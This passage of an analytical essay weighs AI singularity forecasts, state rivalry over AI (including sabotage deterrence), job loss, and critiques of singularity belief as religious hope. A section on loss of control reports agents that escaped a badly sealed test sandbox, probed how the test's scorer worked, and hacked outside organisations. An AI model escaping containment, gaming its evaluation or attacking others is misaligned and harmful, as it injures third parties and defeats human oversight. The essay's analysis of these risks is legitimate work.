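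The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is based on the difference between two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. If the two were equal at the start of a year, then by the end human effort would have grown by 5%, AI effort would be 26 times as large, and the combined total would be about 13 times as large. Discoveries would not increase 13-fold, because bottlenecks in laboratories and factories would remain. The century-in-a-decade figure depends on how much those bottlenecks matter, but even a threefold acceleration would strain institutions.

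A technology becomes destabilising when it can do irreversible harm before the slowest institution whose consent is needed can act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If technology had been moving ten times as fast, it would have made 33 years of progress in those 40 months.

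Governments can act faster when they already have the powers they need. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had prompted the earlier restrictions. So institutions are less helpless than the Treebeard comparison suggests. But these powers let a few officials decide with little scrutiny, and using them routinely would concentrate power.

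AI advisers could also speed up decisions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave every problem to them. Some problems will arise before trustworthy superintelligent advisers exist. Some solutions also have to come early. Agreements to share power, for example, are much easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with the most power.

### Rivalry that rewards haste or attack

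RAND, an American research organisation, models the race to AGI as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks of the technology. Leaders will hurry if they think losing the race would be worse than an accident. The same belief can justify attacking whoever is ahead.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. The rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore threaten sabotage, from quietly corrupting training runs to physically damaging data centres. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine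 of mutual assured destruction. They argue that expecting sabotage should deter every state from rushing to build superintelligence.

A simple calculation shows what the threat depends on. Suppose a state believes that a rival's project, left alone, will succeed with probability $p$ and that this would cost the state $L$. Sabotage works with probability $s$ and costs $C$, including any retaliation. On average, attacking pays if

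$$psL > C.$$

If $L = 100$, $s = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, the state should attack once $p$ is above 0.2. Much of the argument about MAIM concerns whether governments could know these quantities.

The probability $p$ is hard to judge from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that countries will find it harder to watch one another's progress than the three acknowledge. An improvement in a training method happens inside an office, where it is harder to detect than a missile launch. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. A state can't reliably avoid provoking its rival if it doesn't know what would count as provocation.

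It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticised the plan, argues that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Better defences could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles. In the example, if better security cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 0.1, covert sabotage is no longer worthwhile, even if the rival is certain to succeed. If a missile strike works with probability 0.8 and costs 60, it is worthwhile once $p$ is above 0.75. A state that would have corrupted a training run now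 waits longer and then has to consider starting a war.

*The Jackpot Jinx* goes further and claims that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, suggesting that states could stabilise the standoff by making projects more visible and increasing their own capacity for sabotage. But it warns that a country could still build a misaligned system under such a regime.

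Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the strategy aims to make this behaviour more stable. This defence is only partly successful, because there may be no safe way to do that. But it also means the critics' arguments offer little comfort, because if they are right that deterrence would fail, frightened states would still be unable to rely on one another to hold back.

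Rivalry is most likely to turn into conflict when a government concludes that it will soon be unable to catch up with its rival, because waiting then only weakens its position. An existing dispute could make this happen sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could also cut off the supply that both sides' AI projects depend on.

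### Power in the hands of whoever leads

A lead matters more when progress is faster. Suppose two companies are six months apart and the ability of their best systems, on some measure, doubles every four months. The leader's system is then about 2.8 times as able as its rival's. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to two weeks, a six-month lead would equal 13 doublings, making the leader's system about 8,000 times as able.

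A lead in software becomes political power if the leader can turn it into money, weapons or influence before others catch up. Quartz, discussing Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI, summarises the problem as "Power scales faster than institutions do." It also interprets the essay as a positioning statement, since Amodei runs one of the companies that might end up with the power.

The lead may not last, though. Rivals can hire the leader's staff, steal its models or train their own on its outputs, and governments can seize a company's computers. These all take time, so they work better against a six-month lead at today's pace of progress than against one that grows every week.

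The breaking point comes when a ruler no longer needs other people's cooperation. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers were unwilling to storm the parliament building. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove that check, unless they were designed to refuse illegal orders. Kaczynski's elite would then be able to rule without other people's cooperation.

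MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one group to take over. But it would also put powerful systems in more hands, which makes it somewhat more likely that an individual would use one to cause destruction, as Joy feared. The two dangers call for opposite policies on access, and nobody has found a policy that removes both.

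### Sudden loss of income

About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. The change was slow enough that most of it happened as farmers retired and their children chose different work. The same change in a decade would have put millions of people out of work in mid-career. If AI could also do whatever new work appeared, even a slower change would leave people with no other jobs to move to.

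The evidence so far shows lower relative employment among some young workers but no collapse. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version of their study, a year earlier, reported a relative decline of 13%. But the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment.

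These findings are compatible. If a fifth of young graduates worked in exposed jobs and employment in those jobs fell by 19%, about 3.8% of young graduates would have to look elsewhere. If three-quarters of them found other work, graduate unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations. Employers can also shrink a workforce by hiring fewer beginners, and an unemployment rate does not count people who stay at university or stop looking for work. The Stanford gap is therefore more useful for showing who is affected first than for judging whether a general crisis has begun. No such crisis has begun, and the unemployment rate is the better evidence on that question.

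AI has also had modest results in tests of what it can do unaided. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety reported that the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of a set of real projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video games. Newer systems would probably do better, and a firm can cut staff without full automation once one person with AI can do the work of two.

Loss of income becomes destabilising when wages stop supporting a large part of the population before tax-funded benefits can replace them. Moravec thought governments could tax robot industries and keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Even if AI made a society much richer, it could still destabilise it for some years if the tax system lagged behind. People who lived on state payments would also depend on whoever controlled the state, so the loss of wages would make concentrated power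 more dangerous.

### Loss of human control

People might lose control of AI suddenly, if systems escape and become able to prevent a shutdown. They might also lose it through the slow dependence that Kaczynski described, which does not require any system to resist them. In that case, they lose control when nobody understands the systems well enough to run things without them.

The incidents of July 2026 resemble the sudden kind on a small scale. Hugging Face was breached from 11 to 13 July during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. On 30 July, according to Live Science, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also escaped a test environment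 and hacked several outside organisations.

Jon Crowcroft, professor of communications systems at Cambridge, sees the attack as evidence of incompetence, not superintelligence. He told Live Science that OpenAI had not properly sandboxed its models, meaning it had not sealed them off from other computers. He and his colleagues had built a system for Britain's National Health Service that keeps confidential data behind double firewalls, and the country's financial regulator has run trading algorithms in a sandbox for years. He thinks the records of the attack show "a very tedious pile of script kiddie automation", the kind of work unskilled hackers do with other people's tools. Marcus similarly thinks ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack.

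Crowcroft is probably right that better containment would have stopped the breach, and the incident is poor evidence of a singularity. But the sandbox's configuration explains only how the agents got out. Ordinary software in the same badly sealed sandbox would not have attacked anyone, and the agents did so because of their training.

His diagnosis also isn't very reassuring. If a company runs 1,000 tests and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious configuration error, the chance of at least one error is 63%. More capable agents will find smaller gaps. Competent engineers could greatly reduce the error rate, as they have in aviation, but aviation had decades to learn from accidents that each harmed a limited number of people.

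### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted an "option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

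The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Zvi stresses this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and would have gone further himself. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argue that no company or country can slow AI development alone. The tools they have in mind do not exist, so a government that decided to slow AI during a crisis would have to invent them first.

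Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing even if it is sure the other will slow down, whereas in an assurance game, each side would rather slow down if the other does too. The table shows how one company ranks the outcomes, with 3 as the best.

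| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We race, they slow down | 3 | 2 |
| Both slow down | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| We slow down, they race | 0 | 0 |

Both sides may end up racing in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid this in an assurance game, each side needs only a reliable way to see what the other is doing, while a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties for breaking the agreement. The letter suggests that many employees think they are in an assurance game, but their employers, and governments that fear each other, may rank the outcomes differently.

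In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the industry of risking human extinction in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to slow down. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

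Altman's promise is what one would expect in an assurance game, but embedding evaluators costs a company little compared with delaying a product. The other two steps, which would slow development, require rivals to agree. Klainerman doubts that the danger justifies any of these steps. He thinks it is irresponsible to predict confidently that AGI will soon kill everyone, and he expects the warnings to produce a moralising movement that demands a halt to all AI research.

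In November Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself without limits, and said they should not accept a "handover" of society to machines. He thought a good outcome was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path.

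Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's warning but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian instead proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an international deal with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. Wang's warning is more informative as evidence of what an insider believes than as a plan. He has access to unreleased systems, but he also gains if people think Meta is close to building something so powerful.

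### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case against expecting a sudden upheaval is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through people and institutions that keep control of it. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal.

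"AI as Normal Technology" separates three stages that predictions of upheaval tend to merge. Researchers invent new AI methods, developers turn them into useful products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the third. Factories gained little from electricity when they only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

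Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They cite a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this lead hospitals and regulators to demand more evidence, which gives institutions time to respond.

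Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the control of AI. A company would not hand important decisions to a system that had failed at smaller ones, they argue, so people would probably discover a disastrous goal before the system had much power. People can also limit what a system can reach, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect directing and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. They also do not think that competition always rewards recklessness, citing the self-driving car industry, where companies with poor safety records fell behind.

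They advise building resilience, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, instead of restricting AI to a few trusted developers. Such restrictions would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a handful of companies. Someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse has good reason to agree.

Slow adoption is a convincing reply to forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, and the labour data so far fit it. It is less convincing about danger inside AI companies, which can use a new system the day they finish training it. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so hospitals, regulators and customers had no chance to be cautious about it. The argument also applies weakly to rivalry between states, because a general who thinks the enemy is about to gain a decisive weapon will not take forty years to adapt to a new technology.

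The argument that bad goals would show up early assumes that systems behave the same way in small matters as in large ones. This assumption is reasonable for a sepsis program, which cannot detect that it is being tested, but riskier for systems that look for whatever is scoring them.

Hillis had also told Joy that the change would be gradual. But gradual change can still pass a breaking point. In Kaczynski's account, people slowly become dependent on machines by adopting the sort of well-tested, useful products that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to adopt.

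### Whether destabilisation needs a singularity

Each mechanism has a version that could happen with AI systems no more intelligent than people, and some of these versions have begun.

| Mechanism | Without a singularity | What runaway progress would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Legislators spend years on rules for products that change every few months | Decades of progress within one term of office |
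| Rivalry | States race or attack because they fear an imagined advantage | A real advantage that grows by the week |
| Power | Governments and companies use existing systems for mass surveillance | A ruler who needs no soldiers or officials |
| Income | AI does particular jobs more cheaply than people | AI also does whatever new jobs appear |
| Control | Agents damage other people's computers during a badly secured test | Systems that people cannot switch off |

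Rivalry between states is the destabilising risk that depends least on what the technology can do, because states can act on a mistaken belief about it. In the late 1950s many Americans were convinced that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" did not exist, but it helped to justify a large American build-up. States could likewise sabotage each other's data centres for fear of a superintelligence, even if nobody ever builds one.

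Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, rejects the singularity altogether but takes the dangers of power seriously. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," she wrote in a reaction quoted by Common Dreams, adding that there was no risk of superintelligence. Her claim about superintelligence is far too confident, but her first claim does not depend on it. Common Dreams lists mass surveillance, manipulation of opinion, automated warfare and workplace monitoring as capabilities of existing systems.

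Instability is therefore poor evidence that a singularity has begun, and doubting the singularity gives people little reason to expect stability. Runaway progress matters most for whether people can recover from instability. Workers who lose their jobs to ordinary AI can still vote for higher taxes on its owners, and engineers can disconnect an agent that has escaped from a test. If machines surpassed people at nearly everything, voters and engineers might have much less power to correct mistakes.

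AI surveillance and an intelligence explosion also call for different policies. An international pause on the largest training runs would not limit surveillance with existing models, and a law against such surveillance would not slow an intelligence explosion.

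## The charge that the singularity is a religious hope

Some people hope for a singularity and others dread it, but both expect the familiar world to end soon. Religious movements have expected the same for more than two thousand years. Critics therefore describe belief in the singularity as millenarianism, the belief that a total, collective transformation of this world will soon end its present ills. A character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which Krüger quotes, calls the singularity "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the rapture God will rescue the righteous from a world in turmoil.

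### Cohn's five features

"Millenarianism" originally referred to a belief that some Christians drew from the Book of Revelation. They thought Christ would return, set up a kingdom on earth and rule it for a thousand years before the Last Judgement. The historian Norman Cohn (1957), in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, used the word more broadly, for any movement that expects a salvation with five features:

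- collective: the faithful enjoy it together;
- terrestrial: it happens on this earth, not in heaven;
- imminent: it comes soon and suddenly;
- total: it makes life perfect, not just better;
- miraculous: supernatural powers bring it about or help to.

Cohn studied movements among the rootless poor of northern and central Europe between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries. Their prophets, many of them former members of the lower clergy, foretold a final massacre of the wicked, whom they variously identified as the Jews, the clergy or the rich. They said the poor would then live in a kingdom without suffering or sin.

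Kurzweil, Vinge and the company leaders match the list to different degrees.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Vinge | Company leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective | Yes, since he thinks anyone could merge with machines | It affects everyone, but he promises nobody anything | Yes, as an aim |
| Terrestrial | Yes, before it spreads to the rest of the universe | Yes | Yes |
| Imminent | Partly: it was four decades away in 2005, and gradual | Yes: within decades, and sudden | Yes: it is starting now, though Altman and Hassabis describe a gradual process |
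| Total | Very nearly | Total change, but not perfection | No: Altman expects much of life to stay the same |
| Miraculous | No | No | No |

Kurzweil comes closest to promising perfection. Krüger notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book opens by announcing that technology will soon deliver the magic in the Harry Potter novels, and interprets the book as promising to solve all of humanity's problems. But Kurzweil also calls the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian.

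Scholars disagree about whom Kurzweil's singularity would save. Krüger thinks it offers immortality to every living person, whereas Christian tradition makes salvation depend on God's judgement of how people have behaved. The nearest religious parallel he finds is an 1803 declaration by American Universalists that God would finally restore "the whole family of mankind". Kurzweil grew up Unitarian, but Krüger warns against overemphasising this, because other advocates reach the same conclusion.

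The sociologist James Hughes sees a division between an elect and everyone else. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he writes that people who adopt the new technologies early would live long enough to upload their minds, while others might be "left behind". Moravec wrote more bluntly that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Both have a point, because an offer may be open to everyone even if some people die before they can accept it.

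Vinge fits Cohn's features poorly because they describe a kind of salvation, and he didn't promise any. He predicted that the human era would end, and subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". The company leaders do promise benefits, but mostly modest ones by millenarian standards, such as people still swimming in lakes.

None of them relies on supernatural help. If we keep that as Cohn's fifth feature, belief in the singularity is not millenarian, but neither is Communism. Yet Cohn traced the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists back to medieval heresy, according to the memoir *Norman Cohn* (2009), so he evidently saw a resemblance even without miracles. If we drop the fifth feature, Kurzweil's belief is millenarian or nearly so.

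A critic might reply that superintelligence is a god under another name. Fisher and Severini recall that when a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." But superintelligence differs from the god in Revelation because engineers have to build it. They might fail, and other people can check whether they have succeeded.

Hughes also sorts millennial beliefs by what people are supposed to do. Premillennialists think that the world will get worse until God intervenes and that nobody can affect the timing. Postmillennialists think people must build the kingdom first. Amillennialists think the kingdom has already come, or is coming now, although bad things still happen.

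Announcements that the singularity has begun most closely resemble amillennialism. John Humphrey Noyes, who founded the Oneida Community in upstate New York in 1848, taught that the Second Coming had occurred in AD 70. His followers tried to live as if they were already in the kingdom of God, and gave up monogamy and private property. The Collisons similarly ran Stripe on the basis that the singularity had arrived, but they could point to sales figures and asked much less of their staff than Noyes asked of his followers.

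### What the critics add

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble offered an explanation for this resemblance to religion. He argued that since the Middle Ages, Western thinkers have treated invention as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall, and that artificial intelligence, spaceflight and genetic engineering continue this religious project. He also complained that people who want technology to redeem them neglect ordinary human needs. Hughes, who accepts much of the comparison with religion, calls the book "somewhat overwrought".

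In *Technological Millenarianism in the United States* (1997), John Bozeman described such hopes as part of an American tradition of expecting technology to bring about a better world. One example is Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), which describes a perfected Boston in the year 2000. Its readers founded clubs across the country to bring that society about.

Krüger focuses on the idea that progress speeds up. The idea was common in the eighteenth century, when Edward Gibbon described human progress as "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". Krüger also cites the German scholar Ernst Benz, who found an older source in the Christian expectation that history would accelerate as the end of the world approached. Columbus thought the end was near and saw the lands he reached as Satan's last empire, which Christians had to convert.

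Krüger thinks acceleration gives people two reasons to take part. They can expect the benefits within their lifetimes, and a share of them if they commit themselves fully. He compares Kurzweil's lists of technological milestones to the signs that precede the last battle in Revelation. But he notes that Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil say that people cannot know what follows the singularity. This is truer of Vinge, since Kurzweil describes a good deal of what he expects to follow.

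Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared ancient apocalyptic writing with popular books about robotics in his work on "Apocalyptic AI" (2008 and 2010). He found the same pattern in both:

| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A divided world | Good against evil | The powers of machines against the weakness of the body |
| A new world | A kingdom that God creates | A world of computation |
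| Purified bodies | Resurrection in glorified bodies | Minds that live on as software or in machines |

The pattern fits Moravec very well, but hardly fits Altman or Clark, who talk more about abundance and scientific discovery than about escaping the body. The people who feel estranged from the present world also differ. Cohn writes that apocalyptic prophecies began as a way for Jews, and later Christians, to console and strengthen themselves under oppression. Kurzweil and the company leaders are successful and very influential, and what troubles Kurzweil about the present world is mostly that people die.

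In *Software Immortals* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the promise of living on as software is science or faith. According to Krüger, she noticed that Kurzweil compares the Singularity to the sun, which is hard to look at directly. Anselm of Canterbury wrote much the same in the eleventh century about the light in which God dwells. A shared image is weak evidence, but her question about survival is serious. If a program with all my memories would not be me, uploading saves nobody. This would refute a central part of Kurzweil's hope, but it would not affect Good's argument, since machines could design better machines even if no human were ever uploaded.

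The most political version of the charge comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, its early libertarian form;
- singularitarianism;
- cosmism, which wants minds to spread through space;
- rationalism, here meaning the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky;
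- effective altruism, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI and that their vision of utopia descends from twentieth-century eugenics. Fisher and Severini summarise them as arguing that techno-optimism owes less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism.

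The link with eugenics is real, because the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But the acronym is supposed to explain the pursuit of superintelligence, and people in the seven movements disagree about that pursuit. Some want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, while others, including Yudkowsky, want to stop its development. Gebru and Torres's argument is most useful for understanding why some rich people chose to fund AGI, and it can't be used to predict what AGI would do.

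### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The critics say that belief in the singularity descends from religion, that it works as a religion for those who hold it, and that it is false. These three charges need different evidence.

To show that the singularity descends from a religious idea, a critic has to show how that idea was passed on, because people who fear death may invent similar hopes independently. Kurzweil's sixth epoch could plausibly descend from Teilhard through the physicist Frank Tipler, who equated the final state of the universe with Teilhard's Omega Point, and thus with God. Krüger says that Kurzweil then adopted Tipler's idea that intelligence will colonise the whole universe. But the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, whose work Fisher and Severini cite, found only a possible direct link between Teilhard and singularitarians in general.

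Good's argument has no obvious religious ancestor. He was a statistician who had worked on codebreaking machines during the war. But he did have grand hopes. In 1962 he suggested that American and Russian ultraintelligent machines might merge into a world government and guarantee peace, which he summed up as "Oracles of the world unite!", a play on Marx's slogan.

A belief with entirely religious origins can still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked this kind of theory partly because it resembled Genesis. But in 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation coming from every direction in the sky, as the theory predicted, and most astronomers accepted what we now call the Big Bang.

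To show that belief in the singularity works as a religion, critics would need to find out whether it consoles believers, binds them into a community, changes how they live, and survives failed predictions. There is some evidence of this kind about Kurzweil. Krüger describes a 2009 film in which Kurzweil takes 150 vitamin pills a day in the hope of living to see the singularity, and is clearly still affected by the loss of his father. There is very little such evidence about the company leaders, whose reasons for talking about the singularity may be mainly commercial.

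Believers' own descriptions don't settle whether the singularity is a religious hope. Most members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered its 2007 survey were not religious, but people may not notice that they have a need religion used to meet. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association welcome the comparison with religion and see technology as helping to fulfil prophecy.

A comforting belief can still be true. A patient may be relieved to hear that a tumour is benign, but only a biopsy can show whether it is. For the singularity, the relevant test is evidence about whether AI research speeds itself up. The strength of Chan and colleagues' estimates of the returns to research effort does not depend on their readers' religious background.

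The two historical charges weaken the testimony of people who hope for a singularity as evidence that one will happen. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of a singularity within 20 years, and then a well-known technologist predicts one. If such technologists make that prediction 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, your estimate should rise to 43%. If hope leads them to make it 80% of the time even when it is false, your estimate should rise only to 22%. The religious critique is therefore a good reason to discount technologists' confidence but not their data.

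### Replies, and a way to hope critically

The main reply is that an argument should be judged by its premises. Hughes wrote that most extropians had adopted "a form of millennial apocalyptic" called the Singularity, and Yudkowsky (2002) complained in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* that the term was prejudicial and that Hughes had not justified it. The reply is a good defence of Chalmers's version of the argument, which has three premises that anyone can dispute and does not promise salvation.

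This defence was less convincing for Yudkowsky's own early writing. Krüger quotes his *Singularitarian Principles*, which says the Singularity offers a chance at "the true Utopia" and endless growth for every human being. Yudkowsky wrote there that he was working to "save everyone, heal the planet". He also insisted on a sharp distinction between the Singularity and religion, but a reader could accept that distinction and still think his language made the comparison easy.

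Hughes doesn't want people to give up millennial hopes. He thinks they are unavoidable when people contemplate the end of disease or of the world, and that they can do good. Medieval peasants and American civil rights campaigners took risks for a better world partly because they expected it to come. But the Sioux relied on the supernatural power of the Ghost Dance, with disastrous results. Hughes observes that movements for social change did best when they had worldly goals and relied on human effort.

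He advises people to watch for four biases:

- utopian optimism;
- apocalyptic pessimism;
- fatalism, the belief that nothing people do can affect the outcome;
- messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in securing it.

All four, in his view, lead people to underrate politics. Kurzweil's claim that technological trends have continued through wars and depressions encourages both optimism and fatalism. Historians of technology have replied that Kurzweil leaves out trends that stalled. Vinge wrote, "But if the technological singularity can happen, it will," which Krüger calls a tautology. It isn't one, because people could in principle decide not to build something they are able to build. Vinge expects competition to keep them from making that choice, so his claim may be fatalistic, but evidence about treaties and rivalries can support or weaken it.

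There is some evidence that fatalism matters in practice. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a psychological study which found that apocalyptic views predict how people respond to threats, including climate change and AI. According to the University of British Columbia's account, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who believed that divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures. It would be worth finding out whether people who think technology controls its own course react the same way.

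Hughes admits that his list cannot show whether a particular hope or fear is reasonable. People were right to be very frightened during the Cuban missile crisis. Sometimes one person does have a unique role, and humanity could do nothing about a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. People can use the list to decide when to check their reasoning, but they still have to look at the evidence.

His best example is the millennium bug, a forecast that attracted apocalyptic believers but also described a real fault. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that computers would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, and survivalists bought guns, food and generators. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still argue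 about how much of the work was necessary, but many analysts think it prevented serious failures.

Fear can also lead people to prepare for the wrong disaster. Hughes argued in 2008 that apocalyptic worries about bioterrorism had drawn American attention and money away from emerging diseases, which were more likely to cause great harm. The COVID-19 pandemic supports his ranking of the risks, since the virus came from an animal or a laboratory accident rather than a terrorist attack. People worried about superintelligence could make a similar mistake by neglecting less dramatic dangers from AI, though their main worry could still be justified.

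### Doom and denial

Hughes calls Joy a "techno-millennial apostate", and the label fits. Joy and Kurzweil agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when, but disagreed about whether the result would be heaven or hell. In 2005 they jointly condemned scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they thought would help terrorists. Within about a year, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against that strain. Joy and Kurzweil's warning was reasonable, but it didn't account for how other scientists would use the same information.

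Anyone who dismisses Kurzweil because he sounds like a prophet should therefore be equally suspicious of people who predict human extinction. Some of their warnings also follow the traditional form of prophecy, with a date, a small group who understand the danger, and a public that refuses to listen. Hughes adds that millennialists tend to divide society into friends and enemies, which can end in violence. He expects more attacks like the Unabomber's when people single out particular scientists or companies as agents of the apocalypse, and prefers rules that apply to a whole field. Such violence would be wrong even if the danger were real, but it would not be evidence against the danger.

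Confident denial can resemble religion in the same ways. It can comfort people by letting them go on as before, and it can have its own heretics, such as a sceptical professor who changes her mind and loses friends. It can also survive any evidence, if deniers decide after each new machine achievement that the task never required "real" intelligence. Prescod-Weinstein's statement that superintelligence poses no risk is as absolute as anything Kurzweil has written.

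### What happened to the dates

In a review of Cohn's work, The New York Review of Books remarks that people who believe apocalyptic promises rarely study earlier movements, so each new group is unfazed by a record of "100 percent failure". Failed prophecies usually survive because believers either choose a new date or decide that the event happened unnoticed. The followers of William Miller, a Baptist preacher, expected Christ to return in 1844. When he didn't, some set new dates, while the founders of the Seventh-day Adventists concluded that the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven.

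The predicted dates for AI as a whole do seem to have kept moving back. Krüger quotes Bostrom's remark that since the 1940s, the expected arrival of AI has usually stayed about twenty years away. Bostrom calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators", because it is near enough to get attention and far enough away for unknown breakthroughs to happen. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found a similar pattern in a collection of 257 predictions.

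It is less certain that forecasters choose dates that fall within their own lifetimes. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT reported that almost all the futurists she looked at expected technology to make people immortal around the time they themselves would turn 70. Armstrong and Sotala looked for a similar pattern in their larger collection of predictions, which concerned the arrival of AI instead of immortality, and did not find it. Kurzweil doesn't fit Maes's rule either, since he turned 70 in 2018 and would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity.

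The predicted date of the singularity can keep moving later even if no forecaster ever revises a prediction, because each new forecaster may start from the present and add twenty years. To test whether belief in the singularity behaves like failed prophecy, we need to follow the same person's forecasts over time.

| Forecast | Years ahead when made | Result by the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
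| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do by 1985 | 20 | Failed |
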